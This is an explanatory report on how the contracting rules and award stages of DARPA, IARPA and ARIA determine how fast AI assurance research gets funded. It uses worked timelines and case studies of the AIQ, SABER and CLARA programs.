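# How contracting and award rules set the speed of ARPA-style AI assurance funding

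## How an ARPA-style agency turns an idea into a funded project

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds speculative research for the US military. The United States founded it in 1958 as ARPA, and in its early years it funded ARPANET, which grew into the internet, and a precursor of GPS. Two newer agencies follow its design. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which dates from 2007, serves the US intelligence agencies. It passes its research results to them and does not deploy technology itself. The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) opened in January 2023. It has no single government customer and has exemptions from procurement and freedom-of-information law. All three agencies fund work on making AI systems dependable.

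The agencies do little or no research themselves. They pay universities, companies, nonprofits and sometimes individuals to do it. These recipients are usually called "performers" in the US and "Creators" at ARIA. The UK government's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), a policy statement from before the agency existed, compared the person in charge to a product manager in industry, who brings together different kinds of expertise for one product and can start or stop projects as evidence comes in. A permanent laboratory would make that harder, because it would have its own staff and equipment to keep busy. Since the agencies rely on outside organizations, work normally can't start until one has signed an agreement.

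A program manager (at ARIA, a programme director) runs each program, and is usually a scientist or engineer on a short appointment. According to DARPA's *Program Managers*, managers typically serve less than five years, during which they conceive a program, set its milestones and oversee the teams. Their budgets can be large. *Program Management at DARPA*, a 2014 talk by Jackel about running robotics programs there, mentions a later manager who had about $50 million a year for six years. Jackel reported to upper management about once a year on each program and otherwise ran it as he saw fit. Managers have less freedom in choosing whom to fund, because they recommend proposals and someone more senior approves them.

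Because appointments are short, a manager who needs a year to get from an idea to signed agreements has used up at least a fifth of the job before the research starts. AI also changes during that time. When ARIA (2026) introduced a new director for its AI safety programme, it attributed a change in the programme's direction to faster-than-expected progress in the most capable models.

AI assurance is research and testing meant to give justified confidence that an AI system behaves as required. For example, a neural network might steer a small aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Training it to follow the centerline is ordinary engineering. Assurance work starts from a stated requirement, such as that the aircraft never strays more than two meters from the line, and looks for grounds to believe the network meets it. Engineers might run the network on images taken in rain and low sun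 and count the failures (evaluation), or search for small marks on the ground that cause steering errors (robustness). They might also try to prove mathematically that, over a defined range of images, no steering command takes the aircraft past the limit (verification). University groups, defense contractors, startups and nonprofits all have people who can do this work, but they differ a good deal in the kinds of agreement they can sign.

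### What each side owes

Under a procurement contract, the performer must deliver the goods or services the contract describes, and the government must pay for them. According to *DARPA Contracting* (Nuckols, 2025), a briefing from the agency's contracts office, DARPA's procurement contracts reimburse costs, so the performer must also have an accounting system that government auditors have reviewed and found free of material deficiencies. These contracts are governed by the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US federal procurement contracts, and best suit established defense contractors.

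A grant supports work for the general public good without buying anything for the government. The recipient must make an honest attempt at the agreed research, submit reports and account for the spending. Universities are the natural recipients, but many DARPA programs cannot use grants because the work involves prototypes or controlled information.

The flexible option in the United States is the other transaction (OT), an agreement that is not a procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement and is therefore exempt from most of the rules for those. The agency and the performer negotiate many of the terms. A prototype OT is structured around milestones and requires the performer to deliver a prototype. The prototype need not be hardware, so a tool for testing neural networks could plausibly count. A research OT supports an activity without buying anything, and DARPA by default expects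 the performer to pay half the cost.

Freedom to negotiate can slow an agreement, because the parties may argue over every open term. Nuckols writes that DARPA addresses this by attaching model agreements to its solicitations (public calls for proposals) and, in many of them, setting a reasonable profit range in advance.

ARIA chooses between a grant and a contract based on the type of recipient and the maturity of the work. A university normally gets a grant. A company gets a grant for basic research and a contract for anything closer to application. ARIA pays no profit on a grant and at most 10% on a contract, and a contractor that later sells products built on the research owes UK government bodies a discount, up to a cap. ARIA can end a grant if the recipient makes no progress against the milestones and finds no other way to contribute.

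### The stages of an award

**Program approval.** Most awards belong to a program, which someone has to approve first. Jackel spent his first six months at DARPA learning the field before he proposed three programs. His office directors coached him through the briefings, and the agency director made the final decision. DARPA officials test such proposals against a set of questions drawn up by George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977. The first is what you are trying to do (Shortridge, 2024, *The Heilmeier Catechism*). At ARIA, a programme director picks a promising area, collects comments from researchers and publishes a thesis on the programme's aims.

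**Announcement.** The manager then drafts a solicitation. At DARPA this is often a broad agency announcement (BAA). A BAA states a research problem but sets no common specification, and reviewers judge each proposal on its merits. DARPA's staff guide (2023) requires the office director, security staff, public affairs, lawyers, small-business office and contracting officer to review an unclassified draft before the head of contracts approves it. Potential applicants may hear of a program well before the call opens. IARPA (2026) presented five AI programs to prospective proposers in January and released them on April 29.

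**Proposal writing.** DARPA's guide requires at least 45 calendar days between posting a BAA and receiving proposals. Much of the work applicants do in that time is wasted. Jackel typically received five to ten times as many proposals as he could fund, perhaps a hundred, and found it painful to see the work that had gone into the ones he rejected. Agencies now often ask for a short paper first. ARIA's *Applicant guidance* limits these papers to three pages and lets applicants send a full proposal even if ARIA's response is discouraging.

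**Review.** DARPA's guide gives a model schedule of 28 days from the receipt of proposals. Officials check for conflicts of interest by day 3, reviewers finish reading by day 18, the program manager makes recommendations by day 25, and the office director concurs by day 28. The guide allows longer reviews when proposals are many or complex. DARPA's reviewers must be government personnel, though outside experts may advise on parts of a proposal. ARIA relies more on outsiders. At least three expert reviewers besides the programme director read each full proposal, and two of them must come from outside the agency, but none of the reviewers can advance or reject an applicant (ARIA, 2024).

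When DARPA selects proposals, the manager may overrule a reviewer by giving written reasons, and the office director may replace the manager's choice with another. ARIA's chief executive approves the final list. Successful applicants then receive a letter that is easy to mistake for an award. In its sample letter, DARPA tells the applicant that it has selected the proposal for negotiation, that it need not make an award if the parties cannot agree, and that the letter is "not a notice of award or an authorization to incur costs." ARIA's selections are likewise subject to due diligence and negotiation. A startup that hires engineers because of such a letter is spending its own money and may not recover it.

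**Negotiation.** A contracting officer now takes over from the scientists. In the first part, which DARPA calls "fact-finding," the officer asks for documents such as evidence of labor rates, vendor quotes and subcontractors' paperwork. The two sides then agree on the scope, price and terms. ARIA also requires a detailed monthly cost breakdown before signing, if the applicant has not already supplied one.

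How long an award takes depends partly on which organization handles it. DARPA reported in 2016 that the military services made most of its awards on its behalf, so a project could wait in another organization's queue. DARPA (2025) tells small businesses that it can take four to six weeks after the selection letter just to hear from a contracting agent.

Contracting can also go quickly when little is left to negotiate. For small exploratory awards under one office's standing announcement, Nuckols describes an option where the proposer accepts a preset list of conditions and DARPA commits to making the award within 30 days of the selection letter. ARIA expects agreements to be signed within six weeks of telling applicants the result. Both figures are targets, so actual signing dates are better evidence of speed.

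**Signature and first payment.** Signing creates obligations on both sides, but the money may not arrive immediately. ARIA reimburses actual costs in arrears, typically every quarter, and asks for evidence for each item above £100. A team that starts work on the day of signing could therefore pay three months of salaries before it can send an invoice. ARIA may agree to monthly payments to shorten the wait. A university can easily absorb the delay, but a four-person nonprofit might be unable to use the award at all because of it.

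### Adding up the time

If the stages follow one another, the total is a sum:

Time to first payment = program approval + announcement + proposal writing + review + selection + negotiation + signature + wait for payment

"Time to award" is the same sum without the last term, because it stops when the parties sign. The formula overstates the total when stages overlap. For example, an applicant who includes vendor quotes and subcontractor documents in the proposal, as Nuckols advises, completes part of the fact-finding before review begins.

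A hypothetical program takes 150 days to win approval and 40 to draft and clear its announcement. Applicants have 45 days to apply, review takes 28, and the agency sends decision letters 2 days later. Negotiation takes 140 days, signature takes 5, and the first payment arrives 90 days after that. The time to award is 410 days, and the total time from idea to first payment is 500.

If the agency halved its review time, perhaps by hiring more reviewers, it would save 14 of the 410 days, or about 3%. Halving the negotiation time would save 70 days, or about 17%. Even an instant review would save only 28 days, so an agency in this position that wants to move faster should look first at its contracts office.

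The size of any saving also depends on where the count begins, and there are three usual starting points. The clock from the idea starts when a manager begins developing the program. The clock from the announcement starts when the agency publishes the solicitation, and the clock from the proposal deadline starts when applications close. For the invented program they give these times to award, in days:

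| Clock starts at | Original process | Review halved | Negotiation halved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Idea | 410 | 396 | 340 |
| Announcement | 220 | 206 | 150 |
| Proposal deadline | 175 | 161 | 105 |

Halving the negotiation time saves the agency 70 days, which is a 17% improvement on the first clock but a 40% improvement on the last.

Each clock suits a different purpose. Counting from the idea comes closest to measuring how fast an agency can respond to a new problem, but that starting date is the hardest to establish because nobody records when a manager first thought of something. In Jackel's case, the count could start when he arrived or when he made his proposals six months later. The announcement has a public date, and counting from it includes the time applicants spend writing proposals at their own expense. Counting from the deadline isolates what the agency does once it has the proposals.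 For calls that stay open all year, it makes sense to start from the day a particular proposal arrives.

Figures that start from different points therefore cannot be compared directly. An agency that reports 175 days from the deadline may be no faster than one that reports 220 days from the announcement. In the table, both figures describe the same invented program. Converting one into the other requires the length of the missing stages, which agencies do not always publish. ARIA's six weeks and DARPA's 30 days are even harder to compare with these figures, because both start at the selection notice and so leave out the review as well. Counted from that notice, the invented program would take 145 days.

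## Broad agency announcements: DARPA's usual route

US law generally requires federal agencies to award contracts through full and open competition. In an ordinary purchase, the agency writes a specification, bidders offer to meet it, and officials compare the bids. This process suits research badly because the agency often can't specify the result in advance. Writing a full specification for a dependable neural network, for example, would require solving much of the research problem first. Bids are also hard to compare. If one team proposes a mathematical proof and another proposes a new kind of test, officials can't compare their prices as if they were for the same work.

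The BAA avoids this problem because provision 6.102(d)(2) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Part 6--Competition Requirements* can count the selection of research proposals as competitive even if no two applicants proposed similar work. To qualify, the agency must publish a general announcement that names its areas of interest, gives its selection criteria and invites every capable organization to apply. It must then choose proposals through a peer or scientific review.

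The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.016 Broad agency announcement* (2025) sets the rules for BAAs. An agency may use a BAA only when it can reasonably expect meaningful proposals that take different approaches. Reviewers must write a report on each proposal but need not compare proposals with one another. The agency selects mainly on technical grounds, importance to its programs and the money available, and considers cost "to the extent appropriate." An agency normally has to publish a notice of each contract it plans to award, but the BAA's notice covers every contract that results from it, which saves some time.

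The Defense Department's supplement to the FAR, the DFARS, allows broader use of BAAs. Its section *206.102 Use of competitive procedures* replaces the general competition rule for defense agencies, and *235.016 Broad agency announcement* lets them use BAAs for anything from basic research to prototypes. Congress authorized this wider use, according to a 2018 Federal Register notice. It helps AI assurance programs that need a working test kit as well as a theory, since the FAR's general rule for BAAs excludes development tied to a specific system.

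### Program and office-wide announcements

A program BAA is a call for work toward the goals of one approved program and has a fixed deadline. An office-wide BAA is a call from one of DARPA's technical offices for ideas that no current program covers, and it stays open for about a year.

The Information Innovation Office (I2O), which runs much of DARPA's work on AI, published its broad agency announcement, *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-wide* (2023), on October 28, 2023. It accepted abstracts until September 27, 2024 and full proposals until October 29, 2024. Its main research challenge in AI was how to define and create trustworthy systems, so a group with a new way to verify a model could apply without waiting for a manager to design a program around the idea. In the invented example above, that would remove the 190 days of program approval and drafting. The drawback is that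 the amount of money available depends on the quality of the proposals and the office's funds.

Reviewing each proposal individually makes the open-ended format possible. If officials had to rank every proposal, they could not decide on a November proposal until the last one arrived the following autumn.

The newest example is DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), which opened on August 28, 2026 and closes on August 27, 2027. Applicants must send a summary or abstract and wait for a reply before submitting a full proposal, which they may do even if the reply is discouraging. DARPA aims to reply within 30 calendar days. A lead researcher may have only one summary or abstract under consideration at a time, but can send another if DARPA has not replied after 60 days.

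The same announcement offers the accelerated 30-day awards described earlier, for proposals of up to $2 million. DARPA's *Microsystems Technology Office (MTO) Office-wide* (2024) also offered them on the same terms, and DARPA extended that announcement until it had been open for almost 19 months.

If DARPA met all its targets, an applicant on the accelerated route would wait 30 days for a reply to the first paper, 28 days for the review and 30 days for the award. That makes 88 days, plus the time to write the full proposal. This best case gives a minimum to compare ordinary programs with.

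### AIQ from posting to planned start

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), or AIQ, is a program BAA from I2O. It solicits mathematics that would predict how a generative model will do on questions nobody has tried, whereas ordinary tests measure only how it does on the questions they include. For individual problems, DARPA set a target of predictions within 5% of the measured result.

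DARPA divided the work into two Technical Areas (TAs) and solicited proposals for each separately. TA1 teams develop the theory and are likely to include mathematicians, statisticians and theoretical computer scientists. TA2 teams test TA1's results at scale on open models such as Llama. An organization could apply to both but win only one, which presumably stops a team from testing its own theory. The program has two 18-month phases. DARPA offered procurement contracts, cooperative agreements (similar to grants, but with more government involvement) and OTs.

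DARPA posted the announcement on June 4, 2024, and amended it the same day to add criteria for judging abstracts. The original version already required a two-page abstract and barred teams from going further without an encouraging reply. Because FAR 35.016 requires a BAA to describe how the agency will select proposals, leaving out the criteria may have been a legal problem as well as a nuisance for applicants.

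The agency held its proposers' day, a briefing for potential applicants, on June 14, 10 days after posting the announcement. Anyone who first heard the details there had 11 days to assemble a team and write an abstract.

Abstracts were due at noon on June 25. DARPA judged them on the technical idea, the team's ability to explore it and the amount of effort proposed, and an abstract passed if its good points outweighed its bad ones. This stage was much stricter than ARIA's, which is only advisory. It saved unpromising teams several weeks of unpaid writing, but it also eliminated any team with a good idea and a poor two-page summary three weeks after the competition opened.

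**Full proposal.** DARPA took questions until August 2 and full proposals until noon on August 13, 70 days after posting and 49 days after the abstract deadline. A proposal consisted of a technical volume, a cost volume, a cost spreadsheet and a summary slide. DARPA also had to read and answer the abstracts during those 49 days, so a team that waited for DARPA's answer before starting to write had less than seven weeks.

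**Review and selection.** Reviewers weighed scientific and technical merit first, then the contribution to DARPA's mission, then the realism of the costs. DARPA warned applicants against artificially low budgets because they encourage applicants to propose low-risk ideas and use junior staff. It also promised not to evaluate proposals against one another during the scientific review. But it added that it might not have the money for every proposal it found selectable, so officials must make some comparison when they decide which ones to fund.

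If officials kept to the agency's 28-day model schedule, they finished reviewing on September 10, 2024. The announcement set no date for selection letters.

**Negotiation and signature.** The announcement set no deadline for negotiating or signing awards either. Its only later date was January 15, 2025, which DARPA told applicants to use as the start date in their budgets. That is 155 days after the proposal deadline and 225 days after posting. With a 28-day review, it leaves 127 days, about four months, between the selection letter and the start of work.

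The January date was a planning assumption, so it can't be used as AIQ's time to award. DARPA expected to make several awards, and each would be signed on its own date, earlier or later than planned. The date is still evidence of what DARPA considered a realistic schedule when it asked teams to price their work, and it allows a rough comparison with the accelerated route. AIQ's planned start was 204 days after the abstract deadline. An applicant on the accelerated route who spent the same 49 days between the first paper and the full proposal, and received DARPA's reply during that time, would have an award 107 days after the first paper if DARPA met its targets.

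### SABER

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) is closer to military use. Performers build tools for a "red team," which plays the enemy and tries to make AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones fail. The team might place a printed pattern in a field to confuse a vehicle's camera, or tamper with the data used to retrain its software. Most earlier attacks worked in laboratories where the attacker had full access to the model. SABER tests whether they still work outdoors, without that access.

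The two announcements give these dates:

| Step | AIQ | Days after posting | SABER | Days after posting |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Posting | June 4, 2024 | 0 | March 12, 2025 | 0 |
| Proposers' day | June 14 | 10 | March 12 | 0 |
| Abstracts due | June 25 | 21 | March 31 | 19 |
| Last day for questions | August 2 | 59 | March 31 | 19 |
| Request for security guide | none | – | March 31 | 19 |
| Notice of classified proposal | none | – | April 10 | 29 |
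| DARPA issues security forms | none | – | April 17 (expected) | 36 |
| Full proposals due | August 13 | 70 | May 6 | 55 |
| Start date for budgets | January 15, 2025 | 225 | none | – |

SABER's applicants had 15 fewer days to apply than AIQ's, but still more than the 45-day minimum in DARPA's guide. Abstracts were optional, and a team could submit a full proposal whatever DARPA thought of its abstract. The question period closed on the day abstracts were due, so applicants couldn't use it to ask about DARPA's feedback.

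The shorter schedule was tightest for teams whose proposals included classified material. They could not work on that material until they had a security form, which DARPA expected to issue by April 17. If it arrived that day, they would have 19 days before the deadline.

DARPA did more to prepare for the negotiation in SABER than in AIQ. It attached model contracts and model OTs, and told applicants to send any changes they wanted with the proposal. The contracting officer would then see a lawyer's objection to a clause before selection instead of weeks after it.

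DARPA also set an acceptable range for profit in advance. For contracts that reimburse costs and add a fixed fee, it declared any fee between 8.6% and 9.6% of costs reasonable and asked for no further justification. On a project with $3 million in costs, the fee would be between $258,000 and $288,000, leaving at most $30,000 to negotiate. DARPA expected this to shorten contracting times. That seems likely, but the parties could still negotiate the costs, which are much larger than the fee.

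### What fills the months after selection

Much of the delay under a BAA arises because each proposer offers to do different work, which is also what makes a BAA suitable for research. In an ordinary competition, rival bids for the same work are evidence that the winning price is fair. A BAA produces no such bids, and DARPA takes the position in its *Proposer Instructions* (2024) for procurement contracts that BAAs do not produce adequate price competition.

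The contracting officer therefore has to judge the price by examining the costs behind it. Suppose a company proposes three mathematicians for 18 months, a university subcontractor and a large bill for computing. The officer needs reason to accept the salaries, the hours, the subcontractor's budget and the price of the computing. Above a certain contract value, the company must also certify its cost data, unless it obtains an exception. The government can reduce the price later if the data turn out to be wrong, so a careful company checks them before signing. A company whose accounting system hasn't been approved must also get through a review of that system.

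Intellectual property also causes delay. Applicants must list any software or technical data they will deliver with restrictions, the reason for each restriction, and who is claiming it. The prime contractor, which signs with the agency, must compile these claims for all its subcontractors. In AIQ, DARPA strongly encouraged open-source licenses, which make the list short. A company whose main asset is a closed evaluation tool has more to negotiate, because DARPA considers whether such restrictions would prevent the government from using the results.

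The parties may also disagree about publication. DARPA decides whether a project is "fundamental research," meaning work whose results scientists would normally publish and share. It expected AIQ projects to qualify and did not plan to restrict publication. If a selected proposal did not qualify, the team had to either rewrite its statement of work with DARPA or accept restrictions. SABER's performers should expect to need permission before they publish anything, which many universities find hard to accept.

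DARPA also runs a research security check on the senior researchers in fundamental research projects, looking for signs of undue foreign influence. The check is separate from the scientific review and must finish before the final award. According to DARPA's 2023 announcement, reviewers gave the most weight to a person's professional and financial activities over the previous four years. If a university's staff received a high risk rating, the university could propose remedies during negotiation, such as replacing a researcher. But replacing a key scientist may weaken the project, and DARPA could then decline to fund it.

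In the 2024 AIQ announcement, these checks applied to grants and cooperative agreements. By August 2026, DARPA was also applying them to OTs for fundamental research, so choosing an OT no longer avoids them.

DARPA's procurement contracts also involve a good deal of standard paperwork. DARPA lists more than 250 clauses and provisions that may apply, on subjects including cost accounting, patents and drug-free workplaces, though any one contract contains only some of them. A defense contractor will have seen most of these clauses before, but a startup may need to pay a lawyer to explain them.

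Finally, the money may be late. The US fiscal year begins on October 1. If Congress has not agreed on a full budget by then, it usually passes a temporary law that continues existing spending and generally keeps the Defense Department from starting new programs. If it passes nothing, the government shuts down and much of the contracting work stops. SABER's proposals were due on May 6, 2025, so any negotiation still open 148 days later, on October 1, would have run into the shutdown that began that day and lasted until November 12.

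DARPA has targets for some stages, including the review and the accelerated awards, but the AIQ and SABER announcements contain none for ordinary negotiations. I2O's 2023 office-wide announcement let DARPA drop an applicant that failed to agree on terms within "a reasonable time" and did not supply the requested documents. That puts some pressure on applicants, but they have no matching right if the government is slow.

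### What the procedure protects

The procedure has benefits for a field as new as AI assurance. A program manager will know some research groups better than others. A public call with published criteria lets groups the manager doesn't know apply, and written reviews make it harder to reject them without a reason. Individual review also protects unusual proposals, since a mathematician who wants to derive a limit on what a model can do does not have to look like better value than a company offering a ready-made test suite.

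Audit rules matter because most DARPA procurement contracts reimburse costs, and without access to the records the government would have little way of knowing whether the hours it paid for were worked. The rules also let a disappointed applicant for a procurement contract file a protest with DARPA's contracting officer and, if the officer rejects it, appeal to the agency's head of contracting. This is a modest safeguard because both officials work for DARPA, though the law also allows protests outside the agency. A protest can delay the winner's work.

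Two of these protections, the public call and a model review, would account for 98 of the 225 days in AIQ's planned schedule. The call took 70 days, most of which went to the applicants' own writing, and the review would take another 28. Price, terms and security checks had to fit into the remaining 127 days. Audits mostly happen after the award and need not delay it.

The accelerated option is the best evidence that an agency can be quicker without giving up open competition. It keeps the public announcement and the scientific review, and saves time by having applicants accept the terms in advance. It may not work for larger awards, where a pricing mistake costs the government more, or for applicants who cannot accept the standard terms. For a small team with a theory to test, $2 million and a fixed contract may well be better than a larger award that takes four months to negotiate.

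### How IARPA's version differs

IARPA also solicits research through BAAs, but it is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, not the Defense Department. Its announcements therefore follow the general FAR rule, unless a military contracting office makes the award on its behalf.

A more practical difference is when applicants learn about a program. DARPA briefed AIQ's applicants ten days after posting the announcement and SABER's on the day of posting. IARPA briefed applicants for its 2026 AI programs between 88 and 118 days before releasing the announcements. Early notice helps small groups, which may need months to find a partner with a security clearance or an approved accounting system. It also affects comparisons of speed, because IARPA looks about three months faster when the count starts at the announcement instead of the first public briefing.

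### What the FAR rewrite has changed

On April 15, 2025, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the entire FAR to limit it to rules required by statute or essential to sound procurement. *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, a guide from the law firm Wiley, describes two phases. The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, first issued model texts that agencies could adopt immediately as authorized departures from the old rules. Formal rulemaking with public comment follows.

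The FAR Council posted its model text for competition on June 27, 2025, according to its *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025). The text for research contracts followed on July 24, according to Schwabe's *Federal Acquisition Regulations Revised for R&D and Construction*. The changes mostly move the BAA rules and put them in plainer words. The *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 6 still treats a BAA with scientific review as a competitive procedure. That rule is based on statute, so the Council could not simply have dropped it.

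The *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 35 renumbers the BAA provision from 35.016 to 35.102. Reviewers still write a report on each proposal and still don't have to compare proposals with each other. Agencies may now also advertise a BAA on electronic platforms and in communities that the intended applicants use, which could help DARPA reach AI researchers who never look at government contracting sites. The changes to the provision do not shorten negotiations.

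DARPA's August 2026 announcement still cites the old provisions, 6.102(d)(2) and 35.016, while the *Contracting Cone*, a reference site from the Defense Acquisition University, already cites the new one, 35.102. This does not disadvantage applicants, because the old and new requirements are nearly the same.

The permanent rules are still unfinished. The Council proposed its new Part 6 in June 2026 (case 2026-002; Federal Register, 2026). It proposed the new Part 35 on September 18 and took comments until October 19. By then it had begun eight of the 12 rulemakings, with no date for the final rules, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (Wiley, 2026).

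Any gain in speed is more likely to come from Part 15, since DARPA prices its BAA contracts under that part. Wiley expects the proposed changes to Parts 12 and 15 to affect contractors the most, partly because they revise how officials communicate with companies during a procurement. For a team waiting on a DARPA contract, the amount of cost evidence the final Part 15 still requires will matter more than the communication changes.

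## Other transactions and DARPA's short-cycle calls

Much of the paperwork that follows selection under a BAA exists because the award is a procurement contract. In 1989 Congress gave DARPA a way to avoid that paperwork, a type of agreement called an other transaction (OT). DARPA has since designed calls around OTs, aiming to sign agreements within three or four months of publishing a topic.

### From a DARPA trial to two statutes

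Before 1989, the Defense Department believed it could fund research only through procurement contracts and grants. It gave grants only to universities and nonprofits, so companies had to accept procurement contracts to get funding. *The Untapped Potential of the Department of Defense's "Other Transaction" Authority* (Kuyath, 1995) describes the problems this caused DARPA. Some of the most promising ideas came from startups that had little besides intellectual property and a few skilled people. Several innovative companies had no accounting system that met government rules, and often didn't want to work under those rules. Procurement contracts also suited consortia poorly, because they make one member the prime contractor and the others its subcontractors.

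By 1988 DARPA's director, Raymond Colladay, had concluded that the agency needed a more flexible kind of agreement. Retired senior officers lobbied Congress for one, and DARPA received a two-year trial authority on November 29, 1989. Congress made it permanent in 1991 and extended it to the whole Defense Department. By June 1995 DARPA had signed nearly 100 other transactions, for amounts from under $1 million to $370 million. The government paid less than half the cost in nearly all of them.

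That authority, now section 4021 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, covers basic, applied and advanced research. Where practicable, the government may not contribute more than the other parties, so DARPA expects performers on research OTs to pay half. Until December 2021 the department could use a research OT only if an ordinary contract, grant or cooperative agreement was not feasible or appropriate. Congress then removed that condition.

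Section 4022 covers prototypes, including proofs of concept. It grew out of a second trial authority that DARPA already held when Kuyath wrote. The department can give a team a production contract without another competition if it awarded the OT competitively, the OT allowed for a production contract, and the team finishes the project.

### What an OT removes

| Subject | Procurement contract | Prototype OT |
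|---|---|---|
| Terms | Clauses from the FAR and DFARS | Negotiable, usually starting from DARPA's model agreement |
| Accounting | Government-reviewed system if the contract reimburses costs | The performer's own system |
| Inventions | Company must disclose them and seek patents to keep title | Negotiable, and may allow trade secrets |
| Time to apply | Normally at least 45 days for research | No minimum under the FAR |

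The savings could be large. Kuyath cites a 1994 study by the consulting firms Coopers & Lybrand and TASC, which found that complying with defense regulations that added no value raised the cost of contracts by 18%. That figure probably overstates what an AI research group would save, because many of the contracts were for hardware and subject to quality and engineering rules that would never apply to a small software project.

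Section 4021 also lets the government pay in advance, which federal agencies normally cannot do. That could help a small nonprofit that has no money for salaries before its first invoice. Another provision exempts proposals from freedom-of-information requests for five years, so a startup can describe an unpatented method without exposing it to competitors.

OT performers must still follow many rules. Under DARPA's *Program Announcement for Disruptioneering* (2025), they must register in the government's award system, avoid certain banned telecommunications equipment, obey export controls, protect controlled information and disclose conflicts of interest. The security check for fundamental research also applies. The drug-free workplace certification is still required too, according to *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)*, a summary of a 2023 call by the procurement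 website Sweetspot.

### Who can sign a prototype OT

The department can award a prototype OT only if the project meets at least one of four conditions:

- At least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution participates "to a significant extent."
- Every significant participant outside the federal government is a small business, a nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution.
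- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the total cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

A nontraditional defense contractor is a company that has gone at least a year before the solicitation without working on a defense contract or subcontract subject to full cost-accounting standards. Very large companies can qualify. Microsoft and AstraZeneca both appear as nontraditional in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress.

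For AI assurance, the first condition is easy to meet. A university laboratory meets it on its own and owes no cost share. A large weapons maker working by itself would usually have to pay a third of the project's cost. If the call caps a project at $2 million including the performer's contribution, the company would pay about $667,000 and DARPA about $1.33 million. But if the company brings in a university whose verification method is critical to the project, it owes no cost share. Established contractors therefore have a good reason to find such partners, and also a reason to exaggerate their importance.

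### AI Exploration and Disruption Opportunities

DARPA launched AI Exploration in July 2018 to test new ideas in AI quickly and cheaply. It promised in *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018) that work would start within three months of a topic's announcement. DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018) limited each project to 18 months and a total value of $1 million, including any cost share. Each project began with a feasibility study of three to nine months, followed by an optional proof of concept of nine to 15 months.

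The program works through a standing announcement, which stays open for about a year and contains the selection criteria, proposal templates and a model OT. When DARPA has a topic, it posts a short notice with the technical goals and a deadline, and applicants respond to that notice, not to the standing announcement. DARPA therefore settles most of the general terms once and reuses them for every topic.

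Disruption Opportunities apply the same design to the wider interests of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office. Each call stays open for at most 60 days, and DARPA aims to sign awards within 120 days of "idea inception," which a footnote defines as the day it posts the notice. The target therefore excludes the months a manager may spend developing the idea and winning approval. The comparable figure for AIQ, the BAA program described earlier, is 225 days from announcement to planned start.

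An AI Exploration call had to stay open for at least 30 days. If it closed then and review took the 28 days in DARPA's model schedule, DARPA would have 32 days to negotiate and sign an award before the 90-day target. A Disruption Opportunity had a 120-day target, but if it stayed open for the full 60 days, applicants would get all of the extra month and DARPA would still have 32 days. AIQ's schedule allowed about four months for the same work.

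Several features make this plausible. The price cap limits both how much the parties can argue over and how much the government can lose by agreeing to a poor price. DARPA also expects to judge whether a Disruption Opportunity price is reasonable by comparing competing offers, which it assumes it can't do under a BAA. Applicants must still send a cost workbook, but the agreements officer should have less need to check every salary and computing bill.

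Fixed milestone payments remove another large task, auditing the team's hours. DARPA pays an agreed amount when the team completes a milestone, such as a working demonstration. The payment stays the same even if the demonstration takes twice as long as planned, so the performer bears that risk. Kuyath reports that DARPA tried fixed-price contracts with milestone payments before 1989 and found that they often worked badly for research. The method may suit the newer projects better because they are short and the parties can revise an OT's milestones more easily. It's still a poor fit for a team that can't predict when a proof will work.

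Proposals are also short. The 2023 AI Exploration template limited the technical and management volume to eight pages. For a Disruption Opportunity, as in SABER, applicants submit any edits to the model OT with the proposal, and DARPA can reject a proposal whose accumulated weaknesses would require extensive negotiation.

The strictest feature of a Disruption Opportunity call is the deadline for signing the award. DARPA reserves the right to stop negotiating if the two sides have not signed by the date in the call. This should discourage companies from negotiating for weeks over one patent clause. It also puts applicants at a disadvantage, because DARPA can end negotiations even if its own staff caused the delay.

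### CLARA and the 120-day limit

The clearest recent test in AI assurance is DARPA's *CLARA* (2026), a Disruption Opportunity for systems that combine machine learning with automated reasoning (software that draws conclusions by formal logic). In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, program manager Grosof (2026) gave the example of a weapons system with a built-in rule against targets too close to a school bus. Performers must build systems whose outputs can be fully verified by automatic proof and that make no more errors than the best existing method.

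DARPA interprets the word "prototype" broadly. It calls CLARA a fundamental research program, yet all of the program's competitive awards are prototype OTs. According to *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), universities can receive these awards, each is capped at $2 million over two years, and the agency wants the resulting software to be open source.

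The $2 million includes $60,000 in prize money for two hackathons. If a team divided the other $1.94 million evenly over the program's eight quarters, each quarter's milestones would pay $242,500. A small nonprofit might need an early milestone payment.

DARPA posted the call on February 10, 2026. Optional abstracts, with one page of technical content, were due on March 2, 11 days after the information session. DARPA confirmed that deadline when a prospective applicant questioned it. The original target for awards was June 9, according to a blog post by Granted AI (2026), which sells help with grant applications. DARPA (2026) then amended the call to clarify a technical definition and some eligibility rules, and moved the dates back by a week.

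| Days after posting | Rule for Disruption Opportunities | CLARA, original | CLARA, amended | AIQ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abstracts due | none | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| Full proposals due | at most 60 | 59 | 66 | 70 |
| Target award date | at most 120 | 119 | 126 | none |
| Planned start | none | June 2026 | 132 | 225 |

The amended schedule exceeded both of DARPA's limits before any full proposals were due. The slip was only a week and benefited applicants, but it shows that the 120-day limit can move.

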